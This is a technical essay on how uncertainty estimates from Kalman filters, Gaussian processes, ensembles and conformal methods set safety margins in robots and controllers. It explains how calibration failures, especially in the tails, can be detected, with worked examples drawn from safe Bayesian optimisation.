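# Detecting when uncertainty estimates that set safety margins have stopped being reliable

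## How uncertainty estimates set safety margins

An uncertainty estimate is a system's estimate of how large its error may be. It can be a standard deviation, an interval, a set of possible values or a whole probability distribution. Robots, aircraft and power grids rely on measurements and predictions that contain some error, and their controllers often use such an estimate to set the safety margin, which is the room they leave before a limit. The margin grows with the estimate, so a smaller estimate lets the machine work closer to the limit.

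A robot's localisation software estimates that the robot is 1.5 m from a cliff edge, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) uses much the same example to explain why a position alone is not enough, because if the estimate is wrong and the robot is already at the edge, it drives over. The planner can use the standard deviation to allow for such errors. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations, so the true distance is probably between 0.91 m and 2.09 m. Under the same assumption, if the designers accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that the error towards the edge exceeds the margin, the margin is 3.09 standard deviations, or 0.93 m, and the robot may roll forward 0.57 m. If the software had reported a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the margin would be 0.31 m and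 the robot could roll forward 1.19 m, even if its actual errors were no smaller.

Coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. An exceedance occurs when the actual error is larger than the margin or bound meant to contain it, which should happen about one time in twenty for 95% intervals. Calibration is the agreement between the stated uncertainty and the errors that occur. An estimate is calibrated at the 95% level if its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes over many trials, though statisticians also use stricter kinds of calibration.

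### Where the estimates come from

A Kalman filter tracks a changing state, such as a position and velocity, in two alternating steps. A motion model predicts the next state, which adds uncertainty, and a measurement corrects the prediction, which removes some. The filter updates a covariance matrix at both steps, and the planner takes its standard deviations from that matrix. Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *The Kalman filter*, list the assumptions: the system is linear, the disturbances and sensor noise are Gaussian and independent, and the designer knows their covariances. For a robot at rest with no earlier information and a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 m, the stated uncertainty after *n* readings is 0.6/√*n* m, which gives 0.3 m after four and 0.1 m after thirty-six. Most real sensors are not linear, so engineers use variants that approximate the relation between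 state and measurement. The approximation can be very poor, and *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) found published variants overconfident by several orders of magnitude at low measurement noise. One variant scored between 1,300 and 4,100 on an index that compares squared error with stated variance and should be near one.

A Gaussian process learns an unknown function from data, for instance the part of a vehicle's motion that the physics model gets wrong. The user chooses a noise variance $\sigma_w^2$ and a kernel $k$, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. Given measurements at inputs $Z$, the method returns a normal distribution for the function at any new input $z$, with variance

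$$\sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,[k(Z,Z) + \sigma_w^2 I]^{-1}\,k(Z,z).$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part that the data remove, so the variance is usually small near the measured inputs and larger away from them. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives this built-in uncertainty estimate as one reason for the method's popularity in control. However, the estimate depends on the kernel's settings. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) shows that when the lengthscale, the distance over which the function varies, is too long, the error bound grows too slowly away from the data and misses most of the true function there. Users commonly pick the lengthscale that makes the observed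 data most probable. With few data, short and long lengthscales may explain the observations about equally well, so users can easily pick one that is too long.

Neural networks often return a single answer with no estimate of its uncertainty. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks, say five, on the same task from different random starting weights. Engineers then use the average output as the prediction and the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. This assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong. They often do, because little forces them to agree far from the training data. But networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake, in which case all five give the same wrong answer and the standard deviation is close to zero. Valentin contrasts learned predictors in general with classical estimators such as Kalman filters, whose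 calibration follows from their assumptions. Learned predictors have no comparable guarantee, so only testing can support a claim that they are calibrated.

Conformal prediction takes any predictor, collects its errors on past cases and sets the bound at a high quantile of those errors. With 99 past cases and a target of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. With fewer than 19 past cases, the method gives no finite bound at that level. The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that the data would be equally probable in any order, but it doesn't require a normal distribution. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so it is at or below the bound with probability at least 95%. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, make the stronger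 assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Under either assumption, the guarantee is an average over calibration data and new cases, so coverage can be well below 95% in one kind of situation if it is higher in the others.

### From an estimate to a margin

The simplest rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to a distance:

$$d = d_0 + k\sigma.$$

Here $d_0$ is the clearance the robot would need if its position were known exactly, to allow for its length and braking distance, and $k$ depends on the accepted risk. The cliff calculation used $k = 3.09$ and set $d_0$ to zero. If the obstacle's position is also uncertain and the two errors are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 0.3 m for the robot and 0.4 m for the obstacle combine to 0.5 m. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020)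 takes Gaussian states from an estimator such as a Kalman filter and imposes a chance constraint, which is a limit on the probability of collision. Computing that probability exactly is generally intractable, which is one reason planners use simpler distance rules.

A conformal bound can replace $k\sigma$. Natraj and colleagues run planned control sequences on the real system and record, for each planning problem, the largest deviation from the approximate model's trajectory. They then enlarge every obstacle by a quantile of these deviations and shrink the goal region by the same amount. A plan that succeeds in the model under these tighter constraints also succeeds on the real system with the chosen probability, averaged over planning problems of the same kind.

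Model predictive control works out a plan over a short horizon, applies the first action and plans again from the new state. The plan must respect limits of the form $a^\top x \le b$, where $x$ is the state, $a$ picks out the direction that matters and $b$ is the limit. Since the future state is uncertain, the controller applies a tightened limit to its predicted mean $\mu_i$, *i* steps ahead:

$$a^\top \mu_i \le b - \Phi^{-1}(p)\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_i\, a}.$$

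The square root is the stated standard deviation in the direction $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations of margin needed to keep a normally distributed value within the limit with probability $p$. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) derives the formula for models with a learned part.

For a straight cliff edge and $p = 0.999$, this is the earlier rule, except that the covariance $\Sigma_i$ changes along the plan. If each step adds independent noise of 0.1 m to the robot's initial 0.3 m, the standard deviation four steps ahead is 0.36 m and the margin is 1.11 m. Several limits at once require a larger margin. On a square platform, the designers can split the risk of one in a thousand equally among the four edges, which raises the multiplier from 3.09 to 3.48. All these margins depend on $\Sigma_i$ being right. *Safe Machine-Learning-supported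 Model Predictive Force and Motion Control in Robotics* (2023) notes that practitioners often use a Gaussian process's variance directly as the error bound, and that this variance can understate the uncertainty, especially in predictions several steps ahead.

A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state, non-negative where the system is safe, and the controller must not let that number fall too fast. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, who certify margins with a running measure of statistical evidence, write the condition as

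$$h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

Here $\hat f(x_t,u_t)$ is the predicted next state if the controller takes action $u_t$, and $c$ is the safety margin. The constant $\gamma$, with $0 < \gamma \le 1$, sets the fraction by which the controller may reduce $h$ in one step.

Let $h$ be the robot's distance to the edge and let $\gamma = 0.2$. From 1.5 m, with no margin, the predicted next distance must be at least 1.2 m, so the robot may advance 0.3 m. A margin of 0.1 m reduces this to 0.2 m. With a margin $c$, the robot may advance $\gamma h - c$, which reaches zero at $h = c/\gamma$. A 0.1 m margin therefore stops the robot half a metre from the edge, and any closer, it must back away. A margin that is too large can leave the controller with no permissible action.

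Trakas and colleagues define the barrier loss as the amount by which the actual next value of $h$ falls short of the predicted one. If the loss is no larger than $c$, the actual state satisfies $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(x_t)$, and if this holds at every step, the robot never leaves the safe region. An exceedance is a loss larger than $c$, and the exceedance risk is the probability, given everything known when the controller acts, that the next loss will exceed $c$. The controller must set $c$ before the loss occurs, so it needs an estimate, which may be a multiple of a standard deviation or a conformal quantile. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses a conformal quantile and enforces the resulting barrier condition inside model predictive control.

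### Why the estimate cannot certify itself

All three rules assume the uncertainty estimate is correct, and the calculation behind the estimate does not check it. Lall points out that an engineer can compute a Kalman filter's error covariance before the first measurement arrives. The covariance depends on the model and the assumed noise, not on the readings. (In nonlinear variants it also depends on the estimated state, through the approximation.) The Gaussian process formula above uses the measurement locations but not the measured values, which matter only if the user fits the kernel's settings to them. An ensemble's spread measures how much the networks differ from one another. A conformal bound is based on real errors, but only past ones, and it does not change with conditions unless someone recomputes it.

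Suppose the sensor with 0.6 m of stated noise also overstates the distance to the edge by 0.5 m every time. After thirty-six readings, the filter's standard deviation is 0.1 m and the margin is 0.31 m. The planner stops the robot when the estimated distance is 0.31 m, but the robot is then already 0.19 m past the edge. More readings would shrink the margin further without reducing the 0.5 m error.

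The evidence therefore has to come from comparing the estimate with what actually happened. A check needs many comparisons because, as Valentin notes, even an ideal forecaster is occasionally far off. The true state is also often unavailable, a difficulty that *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) raises for Kalman filters. Engineers can instead compare the filter's predictions with its next measurements, but the same fault may affect both.

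*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated drone tracker whose range measurements were off by about 8 m. The measurements had a spread of only 2.3 m, and because they agreed with one another, the filter's stated uncertainty kept falling. Compared with the measurements, the filter's average squared normalised error was 0.55, where a correct filter would give 3, which looks overcautious. Compared with the true positions, it was 23.29, where a correct filter would give 4, so the stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 2.4. The second figure requires the true positions, which the simulator had recorded but a tracker in the field would not have.

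## What counts as calibration failure

A calibration failure is a lasting mismatch between the stated uncertainty and the errors that occur. A single outcome outside its interval does not qualify. Whether a long record of errors shows a mismatch depends on how the engineer averages it: over all cases, within each kind of situation, over time, or only among the rare large errors. An estimate can pass under one average and fail badly under another, and the safety margin may depend on the average it fails.

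### On average or in every situation

Let $X$ stand for what the system knows when it makes its estimate, such as sensor readings and speed, and $Y$ for the outcome. The system turns $X$ into a set $C(X)$ that should contain $Y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% intervals. Marginal calibration means being right on average:

$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} = 1-\alpha.$$

The average covers all the situations the system meets, each weighted by how often it occurs. Conditional calibration means being right in each situation:

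$$P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} = 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the gap with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be marginally correct, provided they cover older patients more than 95% of the time. (This only works if the under-25s are at most 5% of the patients, because coverage of the rest can't exceed 100%.)

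A robot can have the same problem. Suppose it drives on dry floors in 90% of its runs and on wet floors in the other 10%. Its intervals contain every outcome on dry floors but only half the outcomes on wet ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, as stated. If rain then raises the share of wet floors to 30%, overall coverage falls to 85%, although the estimate is no worse on either floor. If coverage had been 95% on both floors, changing the mix would not have affected overall coverage.

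Valentin considers this cancellation worst for safety when the estimate is overconfident at low reported uncertainty and too cautious at high reported uncertainty. The margin is then too small in the cases where the planner works closest to the limit.

Forecasting models commonly have calibration errors that cancel out in the overall rate. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares 14 large pretrained models on 55 sets of time series without training them further. When one of them, Moirai-Small, predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, where only 10% should. When it predicted low pollution, too few outcomes fell below that quantile, so the overall rate looked about right. Applying a single correction to all forecasts barely helped, because it moved both groups in the same direction. Another model,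 Sundial, was miscalibrated overall, with 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes. The same kind of correction removed more than half of Sundial's pooled calibration error.

Errors in short and long forecasts can also cancel when they are pooled. In the same comparison, the calibration error was on average 40% larger when computed separately for each step ahead than when pooled. This matters for model predictive control, which sets a margin at every step of its plan, because an overly large margin at the first step doesn't compensate for one that is too small at the tenth.

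### Why no finite sample can confirm conditional calibration

A robot whose position and speed vary continuously never meets exactly the same situation twice. Each situation $x$ therefore has at most one observed outcome, and one outcome inside a 95% interval is weak evidence about that interval. The engineer has to pool similar situations, which assumes that coverage doesn't jump between them. Barber and colleagues explain that without some smoothness assumption, nobody can rule out a sudden failure at a single point.

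Suppose an estimate always fails in situations that make up 1 in 100,000 cases and is perfect in all others. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing none of these situations, so a test will almost always give the same result as it would for a perfect estimate. More data can reveal rarer failures, but no amount of data can rule out failures that are rarer still.

A finite sample can refute conditional calibration but cannot confirm it. For example, fifty misses in a hundred wet-floor runs would be enough to refute it, so Valentin goes too far in calling it untestable from a finite sample.

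Methods that construct intervals face a similar limit. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every continuous input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent form, in which the method must include every conceivable outcome with probability at least 95%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility result in a different way.

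Calibration is also hard to test for predicted probabilities, such as the probability of a collision. A popular measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between a predicted probability and the frequency of the event among cases with that prediction. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves that no estimator of this measure is reliable for all models and all data distributions, though some weaker measures are testable.

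Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A method can meet it by covering 99.5% of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one such group, the misses make up at most 5% of it. With normally distributed errors, this widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on each side. They prove that no method valid for all distributions can do substantially better. They get better results when they restrict the groups, for example to cases that lie close together.

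In practice, the designer has to list the situations that matter. *Bet on Features* (2026) ranks calibration requirements from weakest to strongest: marginal calibration, calibration with respect to one named feature, and calibration with respect to a list of features. An estimate that fails on any listed feature fails the strongest requirement. For the robot, the list might include the floor, the speed, the lighting and the size of the stated uncertainty. An estimate that passes may still be miscalibrated in situations that nobody listed.

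### Right over time

Long-run calibration concerns a single run of the system. The fraction of outcomes covered must approach the target as the number of steps $T$ grows:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{Y_t \in C_t(X_t)\} \to 1-\alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the set contains the outcome and zero otherwise. This definition requires no fixed population of cases, so it still makes sense when conditions change, and some adaptive methods guarantee it for any sequence of data. But *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that useless estimates can satisfy it too. A method that returns an unlimited interval nineteen times and an empty one the twentieth time has 95% coverage. Long-run calibration also doesn't imply correct coverage in every stretch of a run, a distinction that *conformalForecast* (2026), a time-series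 software package, makes explicit.

Suppose a robot's controller takes ten steps a second and runs for 1,000 steps. Its intervals miss 50 outcomes, which is 5%, but all the misses fall between steps 601 and 650. For those five seconds the robot has no working margin, and at half a metre per second it travels 2.5 m. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a miss, even four misses in a row would occur in fewer than one run in a hundred.

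Clustered misses usually mean that the intervals have the right average width but do not adjust to changing conditions. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) found this in forecasts of hourly prices. Its main model's 95% intervals had the right overall miss rate, but the misses clustered because the intervals did not widen when prices became more volatile. An adjustment for changing volatility overcorrected, making consecutive misses rarer than expected by chance.

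However, exceedances can cluster even when the uncertainty estimates are reliable. A correct Kalman filter's position error carries over from one step to the next, so one exceedance makes another more likely. Exceedances should be independent only for predictions one step ahead, where the system learns each outcome before it makes the next prediction.

Coverage that stays too close to its target can also be a sign of calibration failure. If every interval has exactly a 95% chance of covering its outcome, whatever happened before, 1,000 steps produce 50 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that any method that holds the long-run rate much closer to its target than this natural scatter, on every possible sequence, must repeatedly depart from correct coverage at individual moments, even when the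 data are independent and conditions never change. A near-perfect 95% over every short period may therefore come from intervals that are alternately too wide and too narrow.

### In the tail, where margins sit

The cliff robot's one-in-a-thousand margin is set at 3.09 standard deviations. Checking 95% intervals shows how errors behave near 1.96 standard deviations but provides little evidence about errors near 3.09.

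Suppose the robot's errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal. If it is scaled so that 95% of errors still lie within 1.96 stated standard deviations, the 95% intervals are exactly right. But the error towards the edge exceeds the 0.93 m margin 7.6 times in a thousand instead of once.

The direction of the errors also matters. Correct 95% intervals miss 2.5% of outcomes on each side. If all the misses fall on the unsafe side, coverage is still 95%, but dangerous errors happen twice as often as the designers assumed.

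Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split calibration in the tail into two conditions. The first concerns occurrence: for a high threshold $t$, the actual frequency of outcomes above it should match the average stated probability, so that the ratio

$$\frac{P(Y > t)}{E[1-F(t)]}$$

tends to one as $t$ rises. Here $F(t)$ is the stated probability that the outcome is at most $t$. The second condition concerns severity, or how far outcomes go beyond the threshold once they pass it. For the robot, occurrence determines how often it goes over the edge of its margin, and severity determines by how much.

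Allen and colleagues also show that an estimate can be right on average and wrong in the tail. In one of their examples, outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and predicts an even spread either between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 2. The two errors cancel so neatly that every central interval has the correct coverage. Yet the average stated probability of an outcome above 0.9 is 30%, when the true probability is 10%. The reverse also happens, with a forecast that is exact above a high threshold and poor everywhere else. (The authors use the term "probabilistic calibration" for what is called marginal calibration here, and reserve "marginal calibration" for a different condition.)

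*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, a 2025 paper, notes that even training with a score that puts extra weight on extreme events does not guarantee tail calibration. Tail calibration is also slow to check, because at an accepted risk of one in a thousand, an engineer must observe about 10,000 cases to expect ten exceedances.

### Overconfidence and excess caution

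An uncertainty estimate is miscalibrated if it is too low (overconfident) or too high (overcautious). When it is too low, the normalised errors (observed errors divided by their estimated standard deviations) are too large, and outcomes fall outside the intervals too often. When it is too high, outcomes fall inside the intervals more often than they should.

Overconfidence is normally the dangerous error for a safety margin, though in some systems a larger stated uncertainty can itself cause harm. Excess caution makes the robot stop early or take longer routes. Valentin therefore recommends checks that reject only overconfidence and accept intervals that are too wide. Such checks suit a certification decision. But excess caution in some conditions can offset overconfidence in others, and the excess caution is easier to see, so a designer who never looks for it may miss the problem. In the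 wet-floor example, 100% coverage on dry floors was a clue that coverage on wet floors was below the 95% total.

An estimate can also be too cautious at one level and overconfident at another. With the heavy-tailed errors described above, about 80% of errors lie within one stated standard deviation, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The estimate is therefore too cautious at one standard deviation, correct at 1.96 and overconfident at 3.09. Calling it "overconfident" or "cautious" means little without naming the level.

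### What calibration failure is not

Engineers often watch for distribution shift, a change in the data the system receives. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, describe a common case called covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A robot that moves from a dim warehouse to a bright one receives different camera images, but its position errors may stay well within their stated bounds. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore such benign shifts and react only to those that do significant damage. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise calls a shift harmful when it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal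 level, and for a safety margin the relevant loss is an exceedance, an error larger than its stated bound.

Covariate shift can still expose an existing failure, as when rain made wet floors more common and the estimates were already unreliable on them. The system's own behaviour can also change the data. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) note that data on pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with data from after the car accelerates.

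A single unfamiliar input, one unlike anything in the training data, is a reason to doubt the uncertainty estimate, but the estimate may still be reliable. For example, a Gaussian process is still calibrated far from its data if the errors there grow in proportion to its predicted standard deviation. Estimates can also be unreliable on familiar inputs.

Suppose a car's software predicts a stopping distance of 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and adds a margin of 3.09 m so that only about one stop in a thousand should overrun it. The brakes then wear until every stop takes 4 m longer, and about four stops in five overrun the margin. A monitor that compares camera images with the training images cannot detect this, because the images have not changed. Only the relation between input and outcome has changed, which is the opposite of covariate shift.

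Changes of this kind are hard to detect in general. Lee and colleagues prove that with continuous inputs and no further assumptions, the probability that a test for a changed relation detects any particular change cannot exceed the test's permitted false-alarm rate. Their theorem applies to comparing two unknown relations. A calibration check is easier because it compares outcomes with stated bounds, and a few overrun stops would be enough to raise the alarm.

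Accuracy depends on the size of the errors, and it can change independently of calibration. Suppose an upgrade to the cliff robot's software halves the standard deviation of its errors from 0.3 m to 0.15 m, but cuts the stated standard deviation from 0.3 m to 0.075 m. The margin then shrinks from 0.93 m to 0.23 m. The new software is more accurate, but its 95% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes, and the error towards the edge exceeds the margin about 61 times in a thousand instead of once. Fog, on the other hand, might double both the errors and the stated uncertainty. The robot would then be less accurate and keep a greater distance from the edge, but the risk that the error exceeds the margin would stay where the designers set it.

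### What a designer must specify

No one can check whether an uncertainty estimate has failed until the designer chooses a level, the situations, a time span and a tolerance.

A calibration check should use the same risk level as the safety margin. If the margin assumes a one-in-a-thousand risk in one direction, the check should count how often errors in that direction exceed the one-in-a-thousand bound. Passing a check at the two-sided 95% level is not enough. The check should also separate situations where errors plausibly differ, such as wet and dry floors.

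The time span over which misses are averaged determines how quickly a change shows. If an estimate misses 5% of outcomes for 10,000 steps and then begins to miss half of them, the average over the whole run reaches 6% only after another 227 steps. An average over the most recent 100 steps would show the change much sooner, but short windows also produce more false alarms. A perfectly calibrated estimate with a 5% miss rate would still have ten or more misses in about 3% of 100-step windows.

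The tolerance is the amount of miscalibration the designer will accept. Some tolerance is necessary because, as Valentin notes, a test with enough data will reject even a slightly inaccurate model. He gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.05 in coverage. At the 95% level, a tolerance of 0.01 lets the miss rate rise from 5% to 6%, which may be harmless. At the 99.9% level, it lets the miss rate rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the accepted rate. For safety margins, it makes more sense to state the tolerance as a ratio, such as at most twice the accepted rate.

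These choices all draw on the same limited data. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 stops a day near an edge, a tenth of them on wet floors, with an accepted risk of one in a thousand per stop. Wet floors should then produce one exceedance every ten days on average. A specification might allow fewer than twenty in any hundred days. If the estimate is correct, there will be ten on average, and twenty or more in well under 1% of such periods. If the true rate doubled, the count would take about a hundred days to reach that limit.

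## Why the failure costs more when the estimate sets a margin

Suppose the cliff robot follows a painted line 1.5 m from the edge. Its position errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, but its software reports 0.1 m. The mistake has no effect, because the robot follows the line whatever the software reports. It goes over the edge only if an error reaches five true standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. Now suppose the errors and the reported figure stay the same, but a planner uses that figure to decide how close to drive. It keeps a margin of 0.31 m, about one true standard deviation, so the robot has a 15% chance of going over each time it drives up to that margin.

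The general argument has four premises. The controller computes its margin from the estimate, and it uses all the room the margin leaves. An error larger than the margin can break the constraint. Margins sit in the tail of the error distribution, where a small mistake in scale changes probabilities most. Each premise is open to a reasonable objection.

### From a wrong estimate to a broken limit

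Engineers rarely rely on the computed margin alone. They round up braking distances and add fixed clearances, so a design may contain enough slack elsewhere to absorb a bad estimate. If the cliff robot has 0.2 m of such slack, its total clearance is 0.51 m, or 1.7 true standard deviations, and the chance of going over falls from 15% to 4.5%. That is still far above the 0.1% the designers had accepted. To get back to 0.1%, they would need 0.62 m of slack on every approach, and a robot with that much room to spare has little need for an uncertainty estimate.

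Most machines also spend most of their time far from any limit, where a margin of the wrong size does no harm. If the robot drives up to its margin on only one run in a hundred, the risk per run is 0.15%. But a controller that minimises time or energy tends to work at the limit, because the quickest or most energy-efficient plan often lies there. Choosing plans this way also favours those whose uncertainty is underestimated. Suppose ten routes run along the edge, all with a true standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the software estimates half that for one of them. That route appears to need the smallest margin, so the planner picks it every time. The exceedance risk on the chosen route is 6.1%, although the average over all ten is only 0.7%.

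A controller that measures its position at every step can often recover from an exceedance before it leads to an accident. In the earlier control barrier example, with $\gamma = 0.2$ and a margin of 0.1 m, the robot waits 0.5 m from the edge. If one step ends 0.15 m closer to the edge than predicted, the loss exceeds the margin, but the robot is still 0.35 m away and the barrier condition makes it back off.

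This kind of recovery works if the next error is smaller, but a calibration failure persists. If every step ends 0.15 m closer to the edge than predicted, and the controller stays as close as the condition allows, the distance falls from 0.5 m to 0.35, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.06 m. The robot goes over the edge on the fifth step, even though the controller commands a retreat on four of the five steps.

### Why the tail makes it worse

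Let $r$ be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. If the errors are normal, the chance that an error in the dangerous direction exceeds a margin of $k$ stated standard deviations is $\Phi(-k/r)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Margin, in stated standard deviations | Estimate correct | True value 10% larger | True value twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
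| 1 | 15.9% | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.014% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.62% |

When the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, errors exceed a one-sigma margin about twice as often as predicted, a three-sigma margin about fifty times as often, and a five-sigma margin over 20,000 times as often. Wider margins are still exceeded less often, as the last column shows, but their stated risk is much less trustworthy.

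The calculation also shows that wider margins need more accurate estimates. Suppose the designers will tolerate twice the accepted exceedance rate. With a one-sigma margin, the true standard deviation can be 2.1 times the stated one before the rate reaches that limit. With a three-sigma margin it can be only 8% larger than stated, and with a five-sigma margin less than 3% larger.

Underestimating the standard deviation raises the exceedance risk far more than overestimating it by the same factor lowers it. If the stated standard deviation is twice the true one, a three-sigma margin is actually six sigma wide, and the risk falls from 0.135% to about one in a billion, a reduction of less than 0.135 percentage points. Stating half the true value instead adds 6.5 percentage points. The two errors therefore don't cancel. If the estimate is half the true value half the time and double it the rest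 of the time, the average exceedance risk is 3.3%, about 25 times the intended rate.

Real errors often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which reduces the effect of a wrong scale. If the errors' scale doubles after a margin is correctly set for a one-in-a-thousand risk, the risk rises to 7.3 in a thousand for Student's *t* errors with three degrees of freedom, compared with 61 in a thousand for normal errors, as in the earlier software upgrade. But the correct margin for the heavy-tailed errors is 5.9 standard deviations, nearly twice the normal one, so a designer who assumed normal errors would start with too small a margin.

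### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a machine in few trials, using a Gaussian process to model how performance depends on the setting. Engineers use it, for example, to tune a controller on the real machine, where a bad setting could cause a crash. Safe versions try only settings that the Gaussian process predicts are safe, so they are a good test of the argument above.

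The best-known safe version is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. The user gives it a performance threshold $h$, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit on how steeply performance can change between settings. At each step, SafeOpt computes a lower bound on performance for every setting and uses the slope limit to extend that bound to neighbouring settings. A setting joins the safe set if these bounds imply that its performance is at least $h$. SafeOpt then tries the setting with the widest error band among those that might be best and those that might enlarge the safe set. Settings that might enlarge the set lie near its boundary, so SafeOpt deliberately tests settings with little safety margin.

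The lower bound is $\mu_t(x) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, the Gaussian process's prediction minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a multiplier that makes the error band hold for all settings and all steps at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\beta_t = R\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}\Big[\ln\det(I + K_t/\lambda) - \ln\delta\Big]} \;+\; \|f\|_k.$$

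Here $R$ limits the size of the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values for the settings tried so far. An engineer can supply all of these. But the user must also supply a number $B$ at least as large as $\|f\|_k$, the norm of the unknown performance function $f$ in the kernel's function space. This norm is a kind of energy that grows when $f$ oscillates rapidly, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge.

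Every earlier implementation of SafeOpt appears to have replaced the multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant 2, 3 or 4. The constant 2 resembles a 95% interval, but such an interval applies to one setting at one moment, while SafeOpt needs a band that holds for every setting throughout the run.

To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each one they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. On average, the function left the two-sigma band somewhere in 27% of the data sets, with large differences between functions. (By their description the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval they checked, so some of these failures may lie where there were no data.)

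A function that leaves the band does not always lead SafeOpt to an unsafe setting, so they also ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The last column of their results gives the share of the achievable improvement that the algorithm reached.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
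|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, $B = 20$ (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With $B = 2.5$, the average failure rate of 0.859% is within the permitted 1%, so a check that pooled all the functions would have passed. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and an engineer tuning one machine has only one function. The worst function's failure rate was 13 times the permitted rate.

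In another experiment, the Gaussian process used a length scale four times too long. Fiedler and colleagues report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but also report that the worst function had violations in 943 of its 10,000 runs, or 9.43%. These figures cannot both be right, because every function had the same number of runs and the worst rate cannot be lower than the average. Their summary table omits this experiment, so it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Both are far above 1%, so that part of the result holds if either is correct, but neither figure reliably measures the damage.

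*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) presents the same findings to control engineers. It reuses the 2024 results and does not repeat the two conflicting figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

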